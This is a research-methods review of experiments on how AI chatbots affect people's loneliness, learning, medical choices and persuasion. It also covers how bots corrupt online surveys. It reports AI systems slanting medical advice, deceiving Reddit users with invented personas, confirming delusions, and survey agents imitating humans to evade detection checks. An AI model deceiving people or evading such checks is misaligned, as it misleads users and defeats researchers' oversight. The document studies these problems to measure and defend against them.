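| De Freitas and colleagues | A chat with an AI companion | Before the chat | Right afterwards | Lower |
| Kirk and colleagues | A month with a friendly AI | A month with a cold AI | End of the month | No detectable difference (combined with social ties) |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or topic of the chats | Other voices or topics | Over four weeks | No detectable difference |
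| Li and colleagues | Two weeks of texting a chatbot | One sentence a day in a journal | After two weeks | No benefit |
| Fréget and colleagues | A request for daily personal chats | Carrying on as usual | After 28 days | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without any AI | One day without AI | During the 14 days | Lower |

A person can feel less lonely after every chat and still be lonelier at the end of the month. If she talks to an AI at dinner instead of meeting a friend, the chat may cheer her up that evening but hurt the friendship. De Freitas and colleagues would record the first effect and Fréget and colleagues the second.

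The trials by Kirk and by Fang compare different ways of talking to AI. If a month of chatting with any version made people 0.1 standard deviations lonelier, both trials would find no difference between versions. The trials are evidence that friendliness, voice and topic have little effect on loneliness over a month, but they don't show whether using AI makes people lonelier.

The French and American trials both found more loneliness in the group with more AI, but they support each other less than this similarity suggests because they changed different kinds of use. French participants added personal conversations, while the Americans gave up mostly practical ones. Brooding could explain the French result but play no part in the American one, where people who gave up ChatGPT apparently turned to other people for the help they used to get from it.

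The result from the students is harder to fit into this pattern. Two weeks with a chatbot didn't make them detectably lonelier than two weeks of keeping a journal, but with about a hundred people per group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The students had also just arrived at university, where most of them would have been making friends anyway.

A single trial could test both explanations on the same group of people. Researchers would recruit adults who already use AI for both personal and practical matters, and randomly assign them for four weeks to continue as usual or to give up the personal conversations, the practical ones, or both. If brooding is the problem, giving up the personal conversations should be enough to reduce loneliness. If AI replaces small favors between people, giving up the practical ones should help more. A survey one month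 after full access returns would show which reductions in loneliness, if any, lasted.

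## Experiments inside real products, clinics and schools

Most participants in AI experiments know that they are in a study, and researchers usually pay them to talk to the AI. In a field deployment, researchers run the experiment inside a real product, clinic, school or workplace, with people doing what they would normally do there. Patients who find a chatbot useless will close it, as they would at home. Their decisions have real consequences, and the hospital often has a record of them. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), field experiments also run longer and put fewer limits on how people use the tools.

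Researchers lose some control in return. They can offer people an AI but can't make them use it, and the control group may have other chatbots on their phones. Participants often haven't agreed to take part, or don't know there is an experiment.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, where patients book appointments online about a day ahead. In June 2025, the hospital began sending some patients a link to a medical chatbot they could ask about their symptoms before the visit.

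The researchers randomly assigned 117 of 179 doctors to an exposed group and the other 62 to an unexposed group. Then they sent the link for a random half of the appointments with exposed doctors. They did not tell the doctors about the experiment while it ran.

| Group | Patient got the link | Doctor had other patients with the link | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Yes | Yes | 5,828 |
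| Control | No | Yes | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | No | No | 6,010 |

The chatbot's advice favored tests over medicines. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any warning 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.8 percent for antibiotics and 3.8 percent for traditional Chinese medicine. It usually brought up these subjects itself. Medicines appeared in 59 percent of its replies but only 11 percent of patients' messages. Chen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot favors tests because a developer risks a lawsuit if a recommended drug harms someone but not if a test turns out to be unnecessary.

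The visits themselves changed in the same direction. The table gives the differences between treatment and control in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| | All visits during the experiment | Each patient's first visit | Visits three to six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribed a medicine | −4.6 (−5.8 to −3.4) | −3.7 (−5.3 to −2.1) | −0.3 (−1.9 to 1.3) |
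| Visit included a test | +2.7 (1.1 to 4.3) | +3.6 (1.8 to 5.4) | +1.6 (−0.2 to 3.4) |

These are intention-to-treat effects, and patients used the chatbot before only 17 percent of the visits for which they had the link. Dividing by that share gives a drop of 27 points in prescribing and a rise of 16 points in testing among people who used it. These effects are large for conversations that mostly consisted of one message and one reply. The hospital had sent a separate message encouraging patients to use the chatbot. If that message alone made some of them question their doctors more, the exclusion restriction fails and the estimates for users are too large.

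The experiment also doesn't prove that the slant caused the changes, because everyone in the treatment group got the same chatbot. Having patients write down their symptoms before a nine-minute appointment might have changed some visits regardless of the chatbot's reply. A second chatbot, equally ready to recommend medicines and tests, would have isolated the effect of the slant. Such a comparison looks feasible. Chen and colleagues sent the same opening messages to six other models, which recommended medicines without a warning in 10 to 56 percent of mentions. All six recommended tests freely.

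Hospital records were especially useful for checking what patients said. In a survey after the visit, 84.5 percent of respondents in the treatment group said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90 percent in the control group. But the records showed no detectable difference between the groups in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests their doctors ordered. Only 13 percent of patients answered the survey, and fewer did so in the treatment group, so the difference in intentions may partly reflect who replied.

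Between October and December, the effect on prescribing was gone. The effect on testing was still 1.6 points, 44 percent of the effect at patients' first visits, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. A rough interval for the retention ratio runs from about −0.1 to 1.0, so anything from none to all of the effect may have lasted. The follow-up covers only the 46 percent of patients who came back, though the two groups returned at similar rates. The links had expired by then, so if the remaining effect is real, patients may have remembered the advice or later asked other chatbots.

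The doctors' own habits did not change detectably. Right after the experiment ended, exposed and unexposed doctors wrote prescriptions and ordered tests at similar rates. But during the study, patients had used the chatbot before only about 9 percent of their visits with exposed doctors, so those doctors had little reason to change. The result may not hold where most patients consult an AI first.

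### Four years of text messages

*Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence* (Mata, Russell and Page, 2026) followed people for much longer. It studied 8,708 students who entered California State University, Northridge, in 2018 and 2019. The university randomly chose half of them to receive text messages from a chatbot called CSUNny, in addition to the usual emails. The chatbot sent reminders about deadlines, campus news and encouragement during exams. Students could text back with questions, which the chatbot answered from a bank of prepared replies or passed to staff. The trial is worth studying for its length, but it reveals little about the influence of something like ChatGPT because CSUNny didn't write its own replies.

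In July 2018, the chatbot reminded students who had not yet registered for classes. By August 16, 32 percent of the control group had registered, and the treatment group was 34 percentage points ahead. By September 15, after a second reminder, 98 percent of the control group had registered and the gap had shrunk to 2 points. The reminders mostly got students who would have registered anyway to do so earlier.

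Over four years, the messages had no detectable effect on grades or on whether students stayed enrolled. In the control group, 19 percent graduated within four years. The treatment group's rate was 0.5 percentage points higher, with an interval from about −1.1 to 2.1, so the chatbot is unlikely to have raised graduation by much more than 2 points. Someone who had seen only the August registrations might have expected a much larger effect. In another trial, of a chatbot with a narrower job, Meyer, Page and colleagues (*Let's Chat*) found that messages supporting students in particular large courses raised their final grades.

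In March 2020, when the pandemic closed the campus, the university extended the chatbot to almost all its other continuing students but left the control group without it. This made the control group a long-term holdout, a randomly chosen group that keeps the old arrangement after nearly everyone else has switched.

### Keeping some users on the old version

An AI company could do the same when it releases a new model. Suppose it has 10 million users and randomly picks 1 percent of them, or 100,000 people, to stay on the current version of its chatbot for six months. The rest get a more affirming version. The company then compares users by the group they were assigned to.

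A product test that lasts a week or two can show which version users like, as OpenAI's tests did before its sycophantic update in 2025. But first impressions may not last, as in the month-long British trial where the friendly AI lost most of its early lead. A holdout could also reveal effects that take months to appear. For example, people with the affirming version might gradually consult it on more of their decisions, or fall out with more of their friends.

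The company's logs would show the first of these but not the second. To find out whether users are getting along with their families, the company would have to survey a random sample of each group. Surveying only the users who mention a quarrel to the chatbot would bias the comparison, because affirmation may affect who mentions one.

After six months, the company could move the holdout group to the new version and keep measuring. Any difference that remained after another month or two would come from the earlier period, because both groups would then have the same AI. The first few weeks would be hard to interpret, since the new version would be a novelty for only one group.

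Holdouts are hard to maintain because the company has to keep an old model running and fix security problems in two versions at once. Some users will also notice that they lack a new feature and switch to a competitor, which causes differential attrition. And if the company discovers that the old version gives dangerous medical advice, it can't leave 100,000 people on that version for the sake of an experiment.

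### Taking the tool away

Unlike the hospital or an AI company, a school can stop people from using other chatbots, at least during a lesson. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in this setting with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the lessons in detail.

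The researchers assigned about fifty classes to one of three conditions for four 90-minute sessions. Each session began with a teacher reviewing a topic. Students then practiced with their books and notes, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT (GPT Base), or with one that had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers (GPT Tutor). Finally, everybody took a closed-book exam without a laptop, on problems very similar to the ones they had practiced. These are the average scores out of 100, calculated from the control group's average and the estimated effects:

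| | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor had no detectable effect on exam scores. The GPT Tutor students also had laptops, so laptop distraction can't explain why the GPT Base students did worse. More likely, the GPT Base students copied answers, since their most common message was "What is the answer?" They did not think they had learned less, so a survey of their opinions would have missed the harm.

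The trial's exam came at the end of the same session, so it tested whether a change remains without the AI, but not for how long. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested people twice and found the opposite result. The 211 American undergraduates in the study had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations) on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later, a retention ratio of 0.76.

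The two trials differ in the students' ages, their tasks and how they used the AI. In the American one, 57 percent of the students with access asked for explanations and 31 percent had the AI draft text. Those who mainly had it write for them produced better essays at first, but lost this advantage when they had to write without it. But students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

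*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that other trials have also had mixed results. In one with 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than a control group on a surprise test 45 days later. The surprise was sensible because people who expect a test can study for it, which can hide the difference. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that less educated people who had used AI for a task did somewhat better on follow-up questions without it. But those questions came immediately afterward and were about the same task.

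Withdrawal tests can also be biased before the AI is removed. The first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) excluded anyone who couldn't solve basic fraction problems. People in the AI group could pass this screen with the AI's answers, so more weak students may have stayed in that group and made AI look harmful. The second experiment addressed this problem. Fan puts the effect on unaided performance at about d = −0.42 across the trials, which had 1,222 participants.

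There is less evidence from workplaces. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of colonoscopies at several medical centers. Before the centers introduced AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of examinations done without AI. The doctors may have lost some skill, but nobody randomized the use of AI, so changes in patients or staff could also explain the drop. Hospitals could test for skill loss by randomly choosing some doctors to work without AI one day a week, then comparing how well they and the other doctors perform without it after several months. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) calls for longer workplace studies of this kind and warns that effects measured right after people stop using AI may not last.

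### When the treatment reaches the control group

Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to each condition, so students without a chatbot did not sit next to students with one. Otherwise, a student could have read the answers off a neighbor's screen, an example of spillover, where a treatment affects people who were not supposed to get it.

Spillover usually makes an effect look smaller. At Northridge, for instance, students could forward the chatbot's reminders to friends in the control group. Mata and colleagues could not measure how often this happened, but they cite related work on a course chatbot that put spillover at 10 to 30 percent. If the control group gets a share s of the effect, then:

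measured effect = true effect × (1 − s)

With 30 percent spillover, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 7.

An AI's influence can also spread through people's behavior. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a randomized trial that gave teachers an AI assistant. Their students became less motivated, and the students of weaker teachers also did worse on final exams. Two quarreling sisters might use the same chatbot, with one assigned to the affirming version and the other to the control group. If affirmation stops the first from calling, the second has no call to return. Both sisters then look equally stubborn, and the researchers underestimate the effect of affirmation.

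The usual solution is to randomize groups that have little contact with one another, such as families, schools or towns. This takes more people, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. Thirty students with the same teacher provide less information than thirty students from different schools. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

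Here m is the number of people per group, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. If groups have 30 members and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. A study that would need 1,000 people with individual assignment needs 2,450, or about 82 groups.

Enlarging the groups adds little precision. With ρ at 0.05, a group of 30 gives as much precision as about 12 independent people, a group of 300 as much as about 19, and no group can give more than 20 would. Researchers who need more precision should therefore add groups.

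Researchers must also account for the grouping in their analysis. If they treat 2,450 students in classes of 30 as independent people, they will underestimate the standard error by a factor of √2.45, or about 1.6. A result that seems just significant at the 5 percent level would then have a true p-value of about 0.21.

Randomizing individuals can still be the better choice when spillover is mild. If 30 percent of the effect leaks to the control group, researchers need 1 / 0.7² = 2.04 times as many people to detect the remaining difference, which is fewer than the 2.45 times in the example. The work that Mata and colleagues cite also favored individual assignment at that level of spillover. But the leak makes the estimated effect too small, which matters more to someone weighing the size of a chatbot's effect against its cost than to someone who only wants to know whether there is any effect.

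Chen and colleagues did both, which let them measure one kind of spillover. Neither the control group nor the unexposed group had the chatbot, and the two differed only in whether their doctors also saw patients who had it. Doctors treated the two groups alike, so there was no sign that they carried the chatbot's advice over to other patients.

### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their mind, which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts without telling anyone, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users,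 scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments.

Some of the accounts had invented life stories, including those of a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the AI that users had given informed consent. In a draft, the researchers wrote that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and that users never said they suspected AI had written them.

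The moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended and filed a complaint with the university. They and other critics objected that nobody had agreed to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers replied that they had checked the comments for harm before posting them, and that the findings would help people defend themselves against manipulation by AI.

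The university at first stood by its approval, although Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a warning. Its ethics committee had told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* explains. The researchers eventually decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities in advance.

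The experiment also had scientific weaknesses. Human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, so the comparison between their deltas and the AI's was not randomized. A delta also records what someone was willing to say in public shortly after reading a comment, and they may not have held the new opinion a month later.

The researchers' defense has some merit, because forum users who expect AI comments may read everything more suspiciously. But it is possible to study people in a real setting without secrecy. The hospital's patients could see that they were talking to an AI, and most ignored the link. Students at Northridge could stop the texts at any time, and at most 4 percent did in any year. Reddit users had no chance to refuse, and some may have confided in an AI posing as a trauma counselor.

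Researchers can ask people in advance for permission to include them in experiments over the coming year, without saying which ones or when. This preserves most of the surprise, though people who agree may be more trusting than those who refuse. But experiments can also affect people who haven't agreed to them. On a forum, those people will still read the comments. The hospital's doctors did not know about the experiment, even though it changed their appointments. And if a company randomly gives a woman an affirming chatbot and she stops calling her sister, the sister is affected too.

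## Whom to recruit and how many

Researchers usually choose a sample size large enough to detect the effect they expect. In a study of lasting influence, they should base it on the effect expected at the last follow-up, which is often much smaller than the effect right after a chat.

### Planning for the last measurement

A study's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, and they call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. For two groups of equal size:

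people needed per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold, the 0.84 from the 80 percent power, and d is Cohen's d. The table assumes that a chat has an immediate effect of d = 0.20 and that the same shares of it remain as in the two political persuasion studies, about 40 percent after a month and 14 percent after 5 to 10 months.

| Measurement | Effect left | d | People needed per group | To recruit, if 15% drop out |
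|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the chat | 100% | 0.20 | 392 | 392 (nobody has left yet) |
| After a month | 40% | 0.08 | 2,450 | 2,880 |
| After 5 to 10 months | 14% | 0.028 | 20,000 | 23,500 |

Because the formula squares d, an effect that has shrunk to 40 percent of its original size takes 6.25 times as many people to detect. A study with just enough people to detect the initial effect is therefore usually too small to detect the effect at the last measurement. With 392 people per group, researchers would have only a 20 percent chance of detecting the effect of 0.08 that remains after a month. They would also need an estimate of at least 0.14 to reach significance, so any lasting effect they found would look almost twice as large as it is.

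Researchers can recruit fewer people by measuring the outcome before the chat and adjusting for it, which multiplies the required number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and last ratings. With a correlation of 0.7, the 2,880 people per group become about 1,470. This doesn't help with an act that nobody could have done beforehand, such as apologizing for a quarrel that has just happened.

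Splitting participants evenly between treatment and control also helps a study detect smaller effects. Luettgau and colleagues, who did no formal power analysis, put only about one in nine of their 2,302 participants in the control group. With that split, a simple comparison of the two groups has 80 percent power to detect an effect of about 0.19 standard deviations. An even split would lower that to 0.12.

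### Who signs up for online panels

Most of the studies so far recruited people from online platforms such as Prolific, whose members answer surveys for pay. These pools are fairly small. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts Prolific's active members at 101,954 in the United States, 53,504 in Britain and 12,785 in Canada. A British trial starting with two groups of 2,880 people each would need more than a tenth of the British pool.

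Panel members also know AI well. About 63 percent of the 2,500 members whom Sehgal and colleagues surveyed used ChatGPT at least once a week. The panel therefore suits a study of regular users but not one of first-time users. The survey also underrepresented members with fewer than 100 approved studies, even relative to their share of the panel. Researchers can weight results to match a country's mix of ages and incomes, but weighting can't remove the habits of people who have answered hundreds of surveys.

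The alternative is a probability sample, in which researchers draw people at random from a list of the whole population, such as all home addresses. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* points out that nobody can volunteer for such a sample, which keeps out people who want to take as many paid surveys as possible. These samples cost more and may be too expensive for a trial that needs thousands of people.

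Even a representative sample of the population would contain few heavy users, the people who worry researchers most. If one adult in a hundred talks to an AI companion for hours a day, a trial with 2,302 people would include about 23 of them, far too few to analyze separately. Researchers have to look for heavy users among people who already use these services. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. Those who stayed deeply involved with their chatbots tended to report lower well-being, but the study had no random assignment, so it can't show that the chatbots caused this.

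About a year later, only 439 of the 1,182 people answered again. A trial that lost people at that rate would have to start with about 6,600 per group to end with 2,450. The researchers included 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI, which matters because a follow-up limited to current users leaves out anyone who quit after a bad experience.

The panel studies also exclude teenagers, although *Living with AI Companions* cites a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Research with minors usually requires a parent's permission, and teenagers who hide their companions from their parents are unlikely to ask for it. Researchers could instead recruit through schools, as in the Turkish trial of mathematics tutoring, but parents would probably object more to an experiment on companions than to one on tutoring.

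### What researchers may not expose people to

Ethics committees and safety filters remove the exposures that cause the most concern. In the UK advice trial, a second model checked every reply before it reached a participant, and the chatbot rewrote any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or about 1 percent, would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Blocking those messages was right, but it prevented the trial from measuring their effects.

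The trial also had little in common with the cases in the news, because its participants were ordinary adults who each had a single conversation. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes reports of suicides by people, many of them teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. No ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to months of conversation with an AI that might encourage suicide.

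Researchers can still run experiments with people at risk if the treatment is an improvement on what they already use. For example, they could recruit adults who already talk to a chatbot about their depression, leave half of them with the ordinary product, and give the other half a version that detects warning signs sooner and suggests a human therapist. Nobody would get a worse AI than the one they had chosen. The trial would estimate how much harm the new safeguards prevent. This is only part of the harm the chatbot does, but a company that can add the safeguards would find it more useful to know than the total.

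### Why averages miss rare harms

Suppose a chatbot raises the well-being of 9,990 people by 0.05 standard deviations each and sends another ten into crises that lower theirs by 3 standard deviations each. The average effect is (9,990 × 0.05 − 10 × 3) / 10,000, or about +0.047. An accurate trial would show a small benefit, and the ten crises would barely change the average.

Counting the people who get worse can miss a rare harm, because many people get worse anyway. In the UK trial, about 6 to 8 percent of participants in every group, including those who had only talked about hobbies, had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety two to three weeks later. If 7 percent of people deteriorate without the AI, and the AI makes one more person in a thousand deteriorate, a trial would need about a million people per group to have 80 percent power to detect the difference.

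Some harms are so unusual that a single case would stand out. If a trial finds none, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit for how common the harm could be. If each participant has a probability p of being harmed, the probability that all n participants escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

Zero cases among 2,302 people is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 / 2,302, or about 0.13 percent. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. At 0.13 percent, over 1.5 million of them would be harmed.

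That is an upper limit and not an estimate, since zero cases is also what one would see if the AI harmed nobody. The calculation also assumes that:

- the participants are like a random sample of the users, with the same share of vulnerable people;
- they got the same exposure as the users, although a trial with one filtered conversation is far milder than a year of nightly ones;
- one person's risk doesn't depend on another's;
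- the researchers would have noticed every case.

The last assumption is doubtful whenever people drop out. In the UK trial, 112 participants were missing from the final data, and people in a crisis may be less likely to answer a survey. If the first two assumptions fail in the usual direction, the true rate among users could exceed the upper limit.

Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million participants with no cases. Only a company could run an experiment that large, using a long-term holdout. Suppose it keeps 100,000 people on the old version, and a serious harm affects 1 in 10,000 users of that version but 2 in 10,000 users of the new one. The holdout group would have about 10 cases, compared with 20 at the new version's rate. The company could detect this difference only if it could learn about the cases, for example from medical records that users had agreed to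 share.

To study a rare harm, epidemiologists often run a case-control study, in which they start with people who have suffered the harm, find similar people who haven't, and compare what both groups did beforehand. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 90 of 300 patients with a first psychotic episode had been chatting with an AI for hours a day, compared with 90 of 600 people of the same age and background who hadn't had an episode. The odds of heavy use are 90 to 210 among the patients and 90 to 510 in the comparison group, so the odds ratio is 0.43 / 0.18, or about 2.4. For a rare illness, that means heavy users had roughly 2.4 times the risk of other people.

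This design needs 900 people instead of a million, but it doesn't assign chatbot use at random, and someone who is becoming delusional may stay up all night with a chatbot because of the illness. Chat logs from before the first symptoms would help show whether the heavy use or the illness came first.

Incident monitoring collects reports of harm as they come in. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 accounts from people who reported harm to their own mental health or to that of someone close to them. Many described intensive use and delusional beliefs that the chatbot had seemed to confirm. Such accounts can reveal a kind of harm that no trial was designed to detect, but they can't show how common it is, because the people chose to come forward and nobody knows how many others had similar conversations without harm. A search of the OECD's incident monitor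 found 8 American cases of physical or psychological harm involving chatbots or AI-generated content in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but the increase could come from more harm, more users or more press coverage.

AI companies have the missing information because they know how many people use their products and how they use them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) asks them to share anonymized records of harmful events with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which worrying use led to no reported harm. These cases would be especially valuable as a comparison group.

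### When the participant is an AI

Larger samples are useful only if the participants are people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. He gave it about 500 words of instructions, an invented person's age, education, income and politics, and a memory of its earlier answers. The agent could imitate human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Running the agent on a typical survey cost about 5 cents, and the survey might pay $1.50.

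The agent also produced a strong demand effect. In a well-known experiment, people are more willing to support a military strike on a country if it is not a democracy. The difference was about 9 percentage points in a replication with people and about 34 points with Westwood's agent, which guessed the hypothesis in over 84 percent of trials. If a share c of the sample is AI, then:

measured effect = (1 − c) × effect on people + c × effect on AI

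If 5 percent of respondents were AI, the 9-point effect would look like about 10.3 points. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent exaggerated the effect by only 3 points. AI can also make an effect look smaller if its answers don't depend on the treatment. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* estimates that if 9 percent of participants secretly have a chatbot answer for them, the measured effect can shrink by 10 percent and the required sample can grow by up to 30 percent.

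Follow-ups may be especially vulnerable to AI agents that answer in place of participants. An agent that stored its answers could repeat them exactly a month later, so an effect that had faded in people would seem to have lasted.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a false identity on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behavior over time. They also distinguish AI agents from people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, which has an interest in the question, but their distinction helps explain why measurements of the problem differ so much.

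*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) looked for AI-written answers in surveys of 250 people on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tests to members of seven platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that used a detector outside researchers can't examine.

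| Source | What the researchers counted | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | Not measured | 1% (Prolific) |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | People who apparently hadn't typed their own answers | Not measured | 9% (Prolific) |
| Xu and Malkin | People with at least one answer apparently written by AI | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
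| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed any of five tests for AI | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |
| Retraction Watch | Responses probably not written by a person | 16% | Under 1% (12 companies) |

The 1 percent is the only figure based on people's actual ChatGPT histories. Sehgal and colleagues matched the histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 studies they had completed. Of these users, 68 percent had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but most did so rarely, and 21 people accounted for 64 percent of the cases. The figure excludes other chatbots, which most of these people also used, and many of the studies it averages over asked for little writing. The 6 percent on Prolific includes some false alarms, since 2.4 percent of the people Zhang and colleagues tested in person also failed. Prolific therefore still seems usable, but data from Mechanical Turk are hard to defend.

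Ordinary attention checks no longer separate people from AI. Zhang and colleagues found five tests that do:

- a record of typing, which reveals pasted text and unnaturally even keystrokes;
- a set of questions that AI can answer but hardly any person can;
- two instructions in transparent text, which only a machine would read and follow;
- reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background.

Together these caught every agent whose designer didn't know the tests, but only two-thirds of the runs in which a person helped one commercial agent, ChatGPT Atlas. An agent whose designer knew the tests in detail was never caught, though the designer did not try to get it past reCAPTCHA. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. For now, this makes cheating on low-paying surveys unprofitable, but a study that pays $20 for a follow-up would already be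 worth cheating on. Researchers should vary their tests and keep them secret until the study is over.

Typing records also can't reveal when someone asks a chatbot which box to tick, and about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved ratings, choices or other short fixed answers. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms track each member's suspicious behavior across many studies, which should work well when so few people are responsible for most of it. Asking participants not to use AI may also help. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among 50 people on Prolific who had been asked to avoid it.

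Strict screening can also remove real people. When Pew Research Center applied three methods to the same 11,114 survey responses, 82 percent passed trap questions, 52 percent passed an automated screen, and 36 percent matched a record of registered voters. Matching against voter records excludes the many real adults who aren't registered to vote.

Researchers should screen participants before assigning them to groups, because removing people afterwards can undo the random assignment. If participants start using AI to answer for them later in the study, the best protection is to measure an outcome that researchers can verify independently. For example, an AI agent can easily report that a participant called their sister, but researchers can check with the sister.

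## Preregistration and how to read a null result

Even with enough participants, all of them human, researchers can report an effect that doesn't exist. The easiest way is to measure many outcomes and write about whichever one came out significant. Suppose a chatbot changes nothing, and researchers compare its users with a control group on 20 independent outcomes. Each comparison has a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck, so:

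chance of at least one "significant" result = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Real outcomes are usually related, since lonely people are often unhappy too, and this lowers the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. But researchers can also choose among follow-up dates, drop some participants, or analyze men and women separately, and each choice gives them another chance to find an effect by luck. They may do this in good faith, because once the data are in, it is easy to believe that the outcome that showed an effect was the important one all along.

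Preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis, which researchers make before they see the data. Researchers can still measure 20 outcomes, but readers can find out that there were 20. For example, readers of the three-week sycophancy trial know from its preregistration that satisfaction with social interactions was only an exploratory measure.

Researchers can also correct for the number of outcomes. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 outcomes a p-value must be below 0.0025 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5 percent, but detecting a real effect takes about 1.9 times as many people. Researchers can avoid needing the extra people by naming one primary outcome in advance.

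### Short entries, full plans and registered reports

A short preregistration is a form on a public website that lists the hypotheses, the main outcomes and the sample size. A pre-analysis plan adds the exact calculations, the rules for excluding people and how missing answers will be handled, ideally in enough detail that a stranger could run the analysis.

For a registered report, researchers send their plan to a journal before collecting any data. Reviewers can still improve the design, and if they approve it, the journal agrees to publish the result whatever it is. This removes the main reason to hide a null result. But the review can take months, and in a study of AI, the developer may have replaced the model by then.

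### What a study of AI has to fix in advance

Researchers testing a leaflet can attach it to their preregistered plan. The plan for a chatbot trial has to cover more, because the chatbot writes something different for every participant. The entries below are for a hypothetical trial that compares an affirming AI with a neutral one.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | The dated version, the randomness setting and the maximum reply length |
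| System prompts | The full text for both groups |
| A change by the provider | If the version disappears, stop recruiting and analyze only people who have already finished their chats |
| Scoring of transcripts | The scoring model, its instructions, the cutoff, and a sample for two people to check |
| Broken conversations | Keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if the chat failed |
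| Follow-up dates | Day 30, accepting answers until day 37 |
| Primary outcome and date | Whether the participant has called the relative by day 30 |

If the provider replaces the model halfway through and both groups switch on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but the result is an average over two models. Without a preregistered rule for this case, the researchers could report results for everyone, only the early participants or only the late ones, which gives them three chances of a significant result.

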